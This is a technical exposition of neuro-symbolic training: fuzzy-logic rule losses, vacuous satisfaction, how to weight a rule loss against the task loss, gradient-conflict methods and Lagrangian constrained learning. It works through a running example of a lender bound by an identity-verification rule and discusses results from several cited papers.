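Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the probability of approval and raises the probability of verification, with twice as strong a push on verification. If a step of size 0.1 acted on the two probabilities directly, approval would fall to 0.74, verification would rise to 0.72, and the probability of satisfying the rule would rise from 0.68 to 0.79. With verification held at 0.6, the same step would raise it only to 0.70. Most of the apparent gain in compliance therefore comes from the model assigning the same passport a higher probability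 of verification, which does nothing to establish who the applicant is.

In practice, a network calculates a raw score for each output and converts it to a probability. The imbalance here is three to one when measured at the raw scores. The imbalance grows with v. The slopes on the two probabilities are nearly equal at v = 0.1, but at v = 0.9 the slope on verification is eight times as steep as the other.

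Changing the logic does not solve the problem. At the same point, the Łukasiewicz implication pushes equally on both outputs, Goguen pushes somewhat harder on verification, and Gödel pushes only on verification. The formula treats approval and verification alike, although the lender controls only one of them.

The usual remedy is to block the gradient into the facts. The software still uses the value 0.6 to calculate the loss but treats it as a constant, so the slope on verification becomes zero while the slope on approval stays at 0.588. Altszyler, Brusco and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-shot Multi-Domain Dialog State Tracking Using Descriptive Rules*, describe two ways to do this for a system that tracks what a customer wants. The engineer can stop back-propagation, the procedure that carries gradients through the network, at the chosen part of the rule, or convert that part to a yes-or-no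 value, which has no slope. Altszyler and colleagues wanted to freeze the "if" part of some rules. In "approve implies verified", the fact is in the "then" part, so the side to freeze depends on what the statements mean.

Blocking the gradient into the facts can remove a useful signal. When a rule is background knowledge, that gradient can help the network use one reading to correct another. Without it, a network that reads passports needs its own labels. Blocking is also incomplete if the approval and verification outputs share layers, because changing the shared weights to lower one output can change the other. Nor can blocking correct a reading that is already wrong. This problem is related to reasoning shortcuts, where a model makes correct decisions in training based on wrong concepts.

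*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) defines measures that would reveal such an imbalance. One is the share of the total gradient that goes to the "then" part, which is two thirds for the applicant. Another is the share of the gradient that moves an output toward its label in the data. This second measure would mislead on the lender's 40 unlawful approvals, because they are labelled "approve" and the push toward refusal would count as an error.

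### Vacuous satisfaction

An if-then rule is true whenever its "if" part is false. Vacuous satisfaction means using this to make the rule true without serving its purpose. Under "approve implies verified", refusing an unverified applicant makes "approve" false, as the law requires. But refusing verified applicants also satisfies the formula, so a lender that refuses everyone never violates it. Under the equivalent wording, "not verified implies not approve", the network can make the "if" part false by classifying every applicant as verified. Similarly, a driving network could satisfy "pedestrian implies yield" by failing to detect pedestrians.

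He, Dai and Li (2022) show in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that the common fuzzy losses encourage this. Their test data were colored shapes in which every blue item was a circle and every circle was blue. The network had labels for shape only, and one rule, "blue implies circle", encoded with the Reichenbach implication. It recognized colors correctly at first, but after training with the rule it no longer classified anything as blue. Most items were neither blue nor round, and each lowered the network's score for "blue" only slightly, but there were enough of them for the effect to add up.

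The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose the network gives every applicant an approval probability of 0.8, and gives the 950 verified applicants a 0.9 probability of being verified and the 50 unverified ones 0.1. The slope of the semantic loss with respect to the approval probability is then 3.2 for each unverified applicant and only 0.11 for each verified one. Together, the verified applicants still account for 39% of the push toward refusal, although the rule does not restrict their loans.

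He and colleagues reduce this by giving less weight to cases where the rule's loss is already small, either by ignoring losses below a threshold or by squaring every loss. Squaring would cut the verified applicants' share of the push from 39% to 4%. It would not change the balance between approval and verification within each case, so the engineer would still need to block gradients into the facts.

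Ordinary labels counteract vacuous satisfaction, because training on the lender's lawful approvals raises the probability of approval again. This is why He and colleagues expect the most trouble where labels are scarce or the rules incomplete. In *Semantic Objective Functions*, Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024) propose a different loss, which is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over everything the rule permits. They tested it on the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. A model that began with nearly all its probability on one permitted combination stayed there under semantic loss, whereas their loss spread the probability over both. This prevents a model from settling on "refuse everyone", but it suits the loan rule poorly. Only one of the three combinations that rule permits is an approval, so an even spread would mean approving a third of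 applicants, though identity law doesn't set an approval rate.

### How the logics compare in training

Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with DL2 and seven fuzzy logics, using an algorithm that automatically adjusted the weight of the rule loss. They checked the rules on two versions of each test image, one altered at random and one altered by a search algorithm to try to cause a violation. One set of ten rules was based on everyday similarities between classes. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it must rate "dog" at least as likely as "frog".

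| Logic | Accuracy | Rules satisfied, random change | Rules satisfied, searched change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 62.8% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 58.9% | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Goguen | 52.5% | 97.7% | 79.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Yager | 16.6% | 99.5% | 24.6% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 16.1% | 99.2% | 9.5% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 13.9% | 99.4% | 21.8% |
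| Reichenbach | 13.1% | 99.9% | 13.3% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the last five networks were nearly useless as classifiers. They had learned to give "cat" a low probability even for cats, which satisfies the rule vacuously. DL2 was the only logic that improved both accuracy and compliance. The Gödel result looks odd because a search for violations should find at least as many as a random change does. The search evidently missed many, so the 86% is too high.

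Reichenbach had looked best in the theoretical part of the comparison because it was the only logic whose gradients reliably raised the "then" part when the "if" part was true and lowered the "if" part when the "then" part was false. Lowering the "if" part is logically sound, but it is also how a network comes to satisfy a rule vacuously.

A model can satisfy a rule vacuously even when its compliance score is high and its accuracy holds up. One test with handwritten digits used two rules about the total probability of the even and of the odd digits. With four logics, the model satisfied the rules on over 99% of the searched images, and accuracy was near 91%, about the same as without rules. But it satisfied one of the two rules vacuously on every image. In a test on traffic signs, where the rules contained no implication, all the logics tested raised compliance on searched images from 64%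 to between 89% and 94%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that no logic is best for every task. For an if-then rule, the results suggest reporting both the compliance figure and how often the "if" part was true.

They also used Marabou, a verifier that either proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range or finds a counterexample. The rule required the correct digit's score to stay above a threshold under any change to the image within a set limit. For networks trained with DL2 and with fuzzy logic, the search algorithm found no violation on any test image. At the same limit, Marabou proved the rule for only 21% and 9% of the images it could settle within 30 seconds, and for none with the network trained without the rule. At a quarter of the limit, it proved the rule for 99.8% with either logic and for 50% without the rule. Training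 with the rule therefore helped a great deal, but the search's failure to find violations was weak evidence that none existed. Even a proof covers only one image and its altered versions within the limit.

### Legal rules in judgment prediction

*Judgment Prediction via Injecting Legal Knowledge into Neural Networks* (Gan, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt, made in China, to put statutory rules into a neural network. The researchers collected 61,611 disputes over private loans. Their network read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and predicted whether the court would support, partially support or reject each claim.

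Gan and colleagues did not add a rule penalty to the loss. Instead, they adjusted the network's output by

new output = softmax(old output + ρ × truth of the "if" part),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and ρ sets the strength of the rule. For a rule against supporting a claim, the adjustment is negative. They then trained the network on the adjusted output, so the rules applied both in training and in use. Suppose the network gives "support" 0.8 and the other outcomes 0.1 each, and a rule against support clearly applies. With ρ = 0.5, "support" drops to 0.38 and is still the most likely outcome. With ρ = 1, it drops to 0.27, below the others. Any ρ above 1 would prevent "support" from winning when the "if" part is fully true, and a smaller value lets a confident network overrule the law.

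One rule denied support to claims for interest above four times the quoted market rate. Another covered overdue interest when the parties had not agreed on a rate, and a third made litigation fees depend on the outcome of the plaintiff's other claims. Simple text-matching heuristics extracted facts such as the interest rate, so training could not distort them. The translation from law to formula was loose in places. Gan and colleagues describe the interest limit both as four times the market rate and as 2% a month, which are different rules. The provision on overdue interest specifies when a court *shall* support a claim, but their formula covers only when it should not.

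The rules raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78.1 to 79.3 when averaged over the three outcomes, and from 86.4 to 87.2 when pooled over all claims. With 1% of the training data, the averaged score rose by 2.6 points but the pooled score fell by 0.7. The gains are modest and measure agreement with the judges. Gan and colleagues did not report how often the network still supported unlawful interest, so their results do not show whether it followed the law more closely.

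Later work on predicting judgments covered larger sets of outcomes and used language models. Kun Kuang and Fei Wu, from the 2021 team, also worked on Li, Wu and colleagues' *Legal Judgment Prediction based on Knowledge-enhanced Multi-Task and Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025). *RLJP* (2025) combines first-order logic with language models to predict the applicable article, the charge and the prison term. It derives its rules from patterns in similar past decisions and refines them on cases that are easy to confuse. These rules may well help predict what a court will do, but unlike rules taken from a statute, they can repeat the courts' mistakes.

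## Weighing accuracy against the rules in one objective

Once a rule has a loss, the engineer has to choose λ, its weight in the sum task loss + λ × rule loss.

Some researchers instead weight the two losses with a number α between 0 and 1, as *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) does for models that predict how a business process will continue. If α multiplies the task loss and 1 − α multiplies the rule loss, the objective is equivalent to one with λ = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

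### How large the weight must be

The lender's 50 unverified applicants show what λ does. The lender approved a share p = 0.8 of them. Assume that nothing else in the files separates them, so the network gives them all the same approval probability a, and that the bank's records settle who is verified. The average task loss is then −p ln a − (1 − p) ln(1 − a). The rule permits only refusal, so the semantic loss is −ln(1 − a). The weighted sum is

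L(a) = −p ln a − (1 − p + λ) ln(1 − a),

and its slope is

dL/da = −p/a + (1 − p + λ)/(1 − a).

The slope is zero when p(1 − a) = (1 − p + λ)a, which gives

a = p/(1 + λ).

| λ | Approval probability | Task loss | Rule loss | Decision at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.61 | approve all 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 1.02 | approve all 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | approve all 50 |
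| 1 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.51 | refuse all 50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.22 | refuse all 50 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 0.11 | refuse all 50 |

The model refuses only when λ exceeds 0.6. Below that, the penalty lowers the probability and the rule loss but prevents no breaches. No finite λ brings the probability to zero.

The semantic loss here equals the loss for the label "refuse", so the penalty works like extra refusals in the records. Setting λ = 0.25 is like adding 12.5 refused applicants to the 50, so that 40 of 62.5 records, or 64%, are approvals. The decision changes from approve to refuse once the added refusals exceed 30, because refusals then outnumber the 40 approvals.

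If the files separate the applicants into groups, each group has its own p and threshold, 2p − 1. For a branch that approved 95% of its unverified customers, λ must exceed 0.9. The threshold is never higher than 1, so any λ above 1 is enough for every group, assuming that the network is flexible enough to fit each group, training converges, and the bank knows who is verified.

The threshold also depends on how the engineer defines the losses. With the Reichenbach implication, the rule loss for an unverified applicant is a, and the threshold for p = 0.8 doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. With the original rule loss, the threshold falls to 0.03 if the software averages the task loss over all 1,000 applicants but the rule loss over only the 50 unverified ones, because each unverified applicant then counts 20 times as much in the rule loss. A value of λ from another paper is therefore of little use unless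 the reader knows the exact losses it was used with.

When a network has to read the facts, a very large λ can make the model wrongly refuse verified applicants. Suppose the network gives verified applicants a 0.9 probability of being verified and unverified ones 0.1, and the engineer blocks the gradient into those readings. The λ needed to refuse the unverified applicants rises to about 0.73. The rule loss also pushes slightly against approving verified applicants. If the lender approved 60% of a group of them, the model refuses the whole group once λ exceeds 3.8. Values between 0.73 and 3.8 give the right result for both groups, but the engineer wouldn't know these limits in advance.

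Engineers usually choose λ by training with several values and comparing the results on held-out cases. Choosing by accuracy against the lender's past decisions would lead to a λ below 0.6, because that measure penalizes lawful refusals. The lender should first discard every setting with an unacceptable violation rate, then compare accuracy among the rest.

Several papers, including *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), report that results from the usual combination of task and logic losses depend heavily on the weight. *MoRE-LLM* (2025), which trains a classifier alongside a set of readable rules, argues that a weighted sum cannot give either objective priority. Some engineers raise the weight gradually so that the network learns from data first. In one experiment in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026), the weight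 rose from 0.05 to 0.30 over the first 80 passes through the data. Such a schedule may make training more stable, but in the loan example only the final weight affects the result, and 0.30 would leave the approval probability at 0.62.

Rules can remain unsatisfied even when they don't contradict the labels. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used semantic loss as a penalty on puzzle-like tasks. On sudoku, the penalty raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.15, but consistency with the rules ended between 0.23 and 0.42, where 1 is full consistency. When the data and a rule do conflict, the data loss and the rule loss cannot both reach zero. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) trained a network to imitate a demonstrated path while obeying a temporal rule that the demonstration broke. Slight violations could remain because the imitation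 loss still rewarded staying close to the demonstration.

### Pareto fronts and what a weighted sum can miss

A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one loss without making the other worse. The Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that such models reach. For the 50 unverified applicants, every approval probability from 0 to 0.8 is Pareto optimal, because lowering it within that range reduces the rule loss but worsens the fit to past decisions. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 improves both losses, so 0.9 is not Pareto optimal.

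Minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal model. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) sets out the partial converse that if the losses are convex (they curve upward everywhere), every point on the front minimizes some weighted sum. In that case, no other algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Both losses in the loan example are convex in a, so varying λ covers the whole front, though it reaches a = 0 only in the limit.

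The losses of a neural network are generally not convex in its weights, and the front may have a dent. Suppose the lender counts disagreements with past decisions and breaches, and the network can learn only three models:

- The lenient model approves all 50 unverified applicants. It disagrees with the past on 10 and commits 50 breaches.
- The middle model approves 20 of them, 14 whom the lender had approved and 6 whom it had refused. It has 32 disagreements and 20 breaches.
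- The strict model refuses all 50. It has 40 disagreements and no breaches.

All three models are Pareto optimal. Their weighted sums are 10 + 50λ for the lenient model, 32 + 20λ for the middle one and 40 for the strict one. The middle model has a lower sum than the lenient one only if λ is above 0.73, and a lower sum than the strict one only if λ is below 0.4, so no value of λ selects it. As λ rises past 0.6, the selection switches from the lenient model, with 50 breaches, to the strict one, with none. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes the same limitation for networks that learn several tasks.

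Chebyshev scalarization avoids this by minimizing the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. If each breach counts 1.5 times as much as a disagreement, the three models score 75, 32 and 40, so the second is chosen. According to *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), varying the weights can reach the entire front with this method, whereas a weighted sum reaches only the part on its convex hull. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must balance several goals, found a smoothed version the most robust when the front was far from convex. That version requires an estimate of the best achievable value for each goal, which may not be available.

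If a rule permits no breaches, missing the middle model does no harm, since it is unlawful too. The dent matters more when the law sets a margin, such as a maximum difference between the approval rates of two groups. The most accurate lawful model may then lie in the dent, and an engineer who only varies λ would get models that either exceed the margin or stay far inside it and are less accurate than they need to be.

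### Conflicting gradients

Instead of adjusting λ, an engineer can change how the gradients of the two losses combine at each step. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is obtuse, meaning their dot product is negative. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains that when the gradients conflict, a step that lowers one loss raises the other.

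Take a network with two weights, a task gradient of (1, −4) and a rule gradient of (1, 1). Their dot product is −3. Gradient descent on the plain sum steps against (2, −3), whose dot product with the rule gradient is −1, so the rule loss rises. A method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

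and the same with the roles exchanged. The task gradient becomes (2.5, −2.5), the rule gradient becomes about (1.18, 0.29), and their sum is (3.68, −2.21). This has a positive dot product with both original gradients, 12.5 for the task and 1.47 for the rule, so a small enough step lowers both losses.

*Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, proves that this always works for two conflicting gradients unless they lie on the same line. It also proves that PCGrad favors the larger gradient, and that this bias grows quadratically with the ratio of the gradients' lengths. In the example, the task gradient is 2.9 times as long, and the task loss falls 8.5 times as fast. Scaling the projected gradients to equal length removes the bias.

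The unverified applicants fall under the exception for gradients on the same line. At an approval probability of 0.6, the slopes with respect to the network's raw score are a − p = −0.2 for the task loss and a = 0.6 for the rule loss. Because both losses act through the same score and their slopes have opposite signs, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), a study of language model training, notes that both projections vanish in this case. PCGrad would then leave the approval probability at its starting value, whether that is 0.6 or 0.3, so the lender's compliance with the law would depend on the network's starting weights. In practice, the 950 verified applicants also contribute to the task gradient, which keeps the two gradients from being exactly opposed at first, but this contribution shrinks as the network learns to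 fit them.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients, has the same difficulty. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the standard interpretation that stepping against this average lowers every loss unless the average is zero, in which case no direction does. For the unverified applicants, the average is zero at every probability between 0 and 0.8. These methods can find changes that improve one objective without worsening the other, but they cannot determine which should take priority when the lender's history contradicts the law.

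It would be more suitable to modify only one of the two gradients when they conflict. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) projects the gradient of an auxiliary loss whenever it opposes the main one and leaves the main gradient unchanged. If the legal rule is the main objective, the label gradient can no longer raise the approval probability for unverified applicants, and that probability falls toward zero. The paper also limits the auxiliary gradient to the length of the main one, which would need to change here. The rule gradient shrinks as the network comes to comply, so the limit would eventually stop the network from learning from the labels. *MoRE-LLM* adapts a related method that optimizes a secondary objective only among the solutions that are best for the primary one.

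Giving the rule absolute priority is safe only if the facts are certain. Otherwise, the rule pushes the network slightly toward refusing even verified applicants, and without labels to counteract this, the network would gradually learn to refuse everyone.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work with logical rules. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) translates first-order formulas about cause and effect into a soft logic taken from research on Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs), and uses PCGrad to combine the resulting losses. The whole system outperformed other methods on a real biological dataset, but that result does not isolate PCGrad's contribution. In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) extend LTNs so that each formula can keep its own loss, with PCGrad as one way to combine the gradients. They illustrate the software on small examples and leave systematic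 tests to future work.

The guarantee also no longer holds for a rulebook with many formulas. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a case with more than two objectives in which PCGrad's combined direction opposes one of the gradients, because PCGrad makes only one pass of projections. Repeating the projections until no conflict remains fixes this, but the result then depends on the order of the objectives.

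### Two-stage training of a Logic Tensor Network

De Santis and colleagues tested weighting on real records. They predicted the outcome of a case from its first few events, using one log of hospital sepsis cases, two of loan applications, and one of traffic fines. They collected rules about the order of events, timing, and attributes such as a patient's oxygen saturation. Rules can come from experts or from software that searches the logs for patterns.

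In an ordinary LTN's single satisfaction score, the two label formulas, one for each outcome, can carry little weight. If there were 18 rules and the score were a plain average, the labels would make up only a tenth of it, and each new rule would reduce their share further. De Santis and colleagues first separate the two groups:

loss = 1 − (0.8 × satisfaction of labels + 0.2 × satisfaction of rules).

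They train with this loss for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Then they give each rule a score on the validation set,

score = mean satisfaction × e^(−k × variance of satisfaction),

where k is 1 or 2 depending on the dataset. They drop every rule that scores below a threshold, which they also choose on the validation set, and train for 50 more epochs with the rules that remain. When testing on later cases, they return to the ordinary unweighted LTN loss for those 50 epochs. They keep the weights only in the experiment with compliance-enriched test sets.

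The test on later cases used the first 80% of cases by completion time for training and the remaining 20% for testing. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

| Log | LSTM without logic | LTN, labels only | LTN, all rules | Two-stage LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6 | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Loan applications 2012 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
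| Loan applications 2017 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 66.9 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

(The paper's text at one point gives 70.59 as the two-stage score for sepsis, but in its tables that is the score of the LSTM without logic.)

Adding all the rules without any control lowered F1 on every log. On the sepsis log, accuracy fell from 83% to 21%, which is far worse than guessing and about what a network would get by putting nearly every patient in the smaller class. De Santis and colleagues attribute the drop to vacuous satisfaction, which seems right. Many of their rules end in a prediction, for example that a long wait for antibiotics leads to complications, and predicting complications for everyone satisfies all rules of that form.

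On every log, F1 was higher with both stages than with labels alone. Transformers, another type of network, showed the same pattern. On sepsis, their F1 was 66.8 with labels only, 19.2 with all rules and 75.6 with both stages. The gains over networks without logic were largest on sepsis and the 2012 loan log. They were small on traffic fines, where the rules probably added little because data was abundant.

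The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of pruning, because no version used only one of them. It also measures only prediction. De Santis and colleagues say their method ensures adherence to the rules but report no violation rates, so a model in the last column may predict outcomes better and still often break a rule.

### Whether a legal rule may be pruned

Dropping a rule makes sense if the rule is a guess about the data, such as a pattern in old sepsis cases that turns out to be unreliable. But a legal rule remains binding however poorly it fits the records. A lender that approved unverified applicants could not defend itself by saying that the identity rule was inconsistent with past decisions. De Santis and colleagues' scoring formula does not exempt legal rules from being dropped.

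The loan rule shows how the score would behave. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to λ = 0.25. The LTN loss differs from the one behind the formula p/(1 + λ), but the formula's approval probability of 0.64 for the 50 unverified applicants can serve as a rough guide. The rule's truth is then 0.36 for each of them and 1 for the 950 others. Its mean satisfaction is 0.968 and its variance 0.019, so with k = 1 the score is 0.95 and the rule is probably kept, even though the model would break it every time it applied. If the engineer restricts the rule to unverified applicants, the score is 0.36 and the rule is probably pruned. Without the restriction, the rule would also be at risk if half of all applicants were unverified, because its score would be 0.61. Pruning is therefore most likely to remove a legal rule when breaches are common, which is when the rule is most needed in training.

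A low score is still a useful warning. The formula may omit an exception and need correcting, or the network may be misreading the facts. The staff may also have been breaking the law, which the lender should know regardless of what it does with the model. A safer version of the method would prune only the patterns found in the data and keep every legal rule unless a person removed it after finding that it was mistranslated, repealed or already implied by another rule.

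### Aviation reports and the price of zero violations

Al Machot and Al Machot (2025), in *NASP-T*, did count violations. They trained language models to label aviation incident reports, where one report can have several labels, and used rules such as "engine failure implies emergency landing". Some rules came from labels that often occur together in the training data, and others from knowledge of aviation. The rules are expectations rather than law, and each has a confidence weight, such as 0.85 for the engine rule.

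The objective is the ordinary label loss plus a penalty based on the Łukasiewicz implication. The penalty is the amount by which the predicted probability of a rule's "if" label exceeds that of its "then" label, or zero if it doesn't. Al Machot and Al Machot average this over reports and rules and multiply it by a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They also copy training reports that break a rule, fill in the missing label in each copy, and add the copies to the training set, enlarging it by 10% to 15%.

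The experiments tested DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa on 7,077 reports. Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Rule weight | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | none | 0.632 | 0.589 | 323 |
| DistilBERT | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.587 | 332 |
| DistilBERT | 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.589 | 101 |
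| DistilBERT | 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.588 | 44 |
| DeBERTa | none | 0.506 | 0.448 | 1,159 |
| DeBERTa | 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.487 | 797 |
| DeBERTa | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0 |
| DeBERTa | 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0 |

For DistilBERT, the heaviest weight removed 86% of the violations without lowering micro-F1. The lightest weight had no visible benefit, much like a λ below the threshold in the loan example. The added copies were present at every weight, so the drop from 332 to 44 violations must come mainly from the penalty.

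At a weight of 0.5, DeBERTa had no violations, but its macro-F1 fell to 0.067. It had evidently stopped predicting most labels, and so satisfied the rules only because it rarely predicted the labels that trigger them. The same weight had helped the other network, on the same data and with the same rules. Al Machot and Al Machot define a violation rate among the cases where the model predicts the "if" label, which would have helped to reveal this problem, but they report only total counts and counts per document.

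The added copies would be crude but effective for the lender. If each of the 40 unlawful approvals were copied and the copy relabelled "refuse", 40 of the 90 records of unverified applicants would be approvals. The trained model would give these applicants an approval probability of 0.44, the same as with λ = 0.8, and refuse them all. The side effect is worse in the aviation data, where the copy of a normal landing after an engine failure records an emergency landing that never took place.

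## Treating the rules as limits the training must meet

An engineer who sets λ directly learns how well the model complies only after training. It is easier to decide how much violation is acceptable. Constrained learning starts from that decision and solves

minimize task loss, subject to rule loss ≤ c,

where c is the cap. The engineer picks c, and the training algorithm finds the weight needed to meet it.

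Suppose the lender wants the 50 unverified applicants to have an approval probability of at most 0.1. Their semantic loss must then be at most −ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.105, so c = 0.105. The Lagrangian puts the task loss and the cap into one expression:

L(a, λ) = −p ln a − (1 − p) ln(1 − a) + λ(−ln(1 − a) − c).

Here λ is a nonnegative Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the term −λc does not affect the best a, so the minimum is at a = p/(1 + λ), as with a fixed weight. With p = 0.8, the probability reaches 0.1 when λ = 7.

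### Finding the multiplier

The algorithm can find this value without the formula by alternating two steps. In the first, it trains the network with the current multiplier. In the second, it adjusts the multiplier by the amount the rule loss exceeds the cap:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (rule loss − c)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model is over the cap and falls when there is room to spare. Researchers call the network's weights the primal variables and the multipliers the dual variables, so this is primal-dual training. The table starts from λ = 0 and uses η = 1.

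| | λ | Approval probability | Rule loss | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| After the first update | 1.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| After the second update | 1.78 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the lender would refuse all 50 after the first update, but the probability is still well above the limit. The updates shrink as the probability nears the limit, and it takes about 100 to reach 0.11. With η = 10, the first update overshoots to λ = 15, which lowers the probability to 0.05, and λ then gradually falls toward 7.

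### The price of a rule

The final multiplier is the rate at which the task loss would fall if the lender loosened the cap. Raising the cap by 0.01 lowers the best achievable task loss from 1.863 to 1.797. This drop of 0.067 is close to the 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 expected from a multiplier of 7.

The Lagrange multiplier on the cap depends on the staff's past decisions. It is 8.5 in a branch that approved 95% of unverified applicants. In a branch that approved 5%, ordinary training already meets the cap, so the multiplier is zero. Since the task loss measures agreement with past decisions, a high multiplier here reflects the lender's past breaches rather than a real burden of obeying the law.

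The multiplier, like a fixed weight, depends on how the losses are defined. If the lender caps the probability instead of its semantic loss, the same model has a multiplier of 7.8.

No finite multiplier can enforce a cap of zero on the rule loss. The loss always stays slightly above zero, so the multiplier keeps rising, more and more slowly, without settling.

### Multipliers for logical rules

*A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for logical rules. It translates each rule into a fuzzy truth value and measures how far that value falls short of 1. It then adds up each rule's shortfalls over all training examples, so it needs one multiplier per rule instead of one for each combination of rule and example. The network first trains without the rules. After that, the algorithm updates the multipliers every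 few training steps, and the gap between updates grows over time. Because the target is a total shortfall of zero, the multipliers can rise but never fall.

The table shows two of their tasks. Semantic role labeling, scored by F1, identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. Entity typing, scored by mean average precision, assigns categories to people and things.

| Task and share of training data | Score, no rules | Score, rules | Violations, no rules | Violations, rules |
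|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, 1% | 63.0 | 66.2 | 14,857 | 9,406 |
| Semantic roles, 10% | 76.0 | 77.2 | 7,704 | 5,836 |
| Entity types, 5% | 68.6 | 80.1 | 22,715 | 25 |
| Entity types, 100% | 70.5 | 82.8 | 22,359 | 12 |

Nandwani and colleagues call their constraints hard, but the trained networks could still break them, and often did when labeling semantic roles. Some of the rules for that task refer to a sentence's grammatical phrases, which the network had to infer for test sentences. With 1% of the data, training without the constraints and correcting the output at prediction time worked better than constrained training alone, giving an F1 of 67.9 and 5,737 violations. Combining constrained training with this correction gave the best result.

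Like the lender's records, the training labels in the entity data broke the rules, with 634,544 violations of one family of rules across 294,781 entities. The network still learned to follow the rules almost perfectly. But those rules are background knowledge, and Nandwani and colleagues suspect that labels were missing or wrong, so following the rules could raise the score.

They also compared their method with a fixed weight. The best fixed weight gave about the same results and was equal to the average of the learned multipliers. Learning the multipliers removed the need to search for that weight.

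Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) found in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* that a badly chosen fixed weight can be worse than none. Their learned multipliers start at zero and change after each pass through the data. In one test, a network predicted the error of a computation from the numerical precision of its variables, under the rule that more precision should never increase the error. With 200 training examples, the network broke this rule 9.6 times on average when trained without it, 35.8 times with every weight fixed at 1, and 7.4 times with learned multipliers. With 1,000 examples, the averages were 0.4, 5.7 and 0.5, so the fixed weights still did harm and the learned multipliers no longer helped.

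On power grids, fixed weights removed most of the violations, and the further gain from learned multipliers varied by grid. For a grid with 300 connection points, the voltages predicted without constraints were 31.7% away from the nearest feasible values, compared with 0.24% with fixed weights and 0.20% with learned multipliers. For a grid with 30 connection points, the distance was 83.1% without constraints, 0.094% with fixed weights and 0.004% with learned multipliers. Learned multipliers also made the predictions more accurate, reducing the average error in the power flows on the larger grid from 26.9% with fixed weights to 1.1%. The constrained models also had the benefit of starting from a known nearby state of the grid, so the constraints may not account for all of the improvement. Van Hentenryck, one of the 2020 team, and others have continued to work on learning for power systems.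 *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a version in which a second network predicts suitable multipliers for each problem.

*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a design that puts the constraints on the weights instead of the decisions. Each neuron represents a logical connective. A neuron for "x and y" calculates

β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With β, w₁ and w₂ all equal to 1, this is the Łukasiewicz "and". If training reduced w₂ to zero, the neuron would ignore y and no longer mean "and", so the weights have to stay within limits. These limits also involve a threshold for what counts as true, which the network can learn too, and this makes the problem non-convex.

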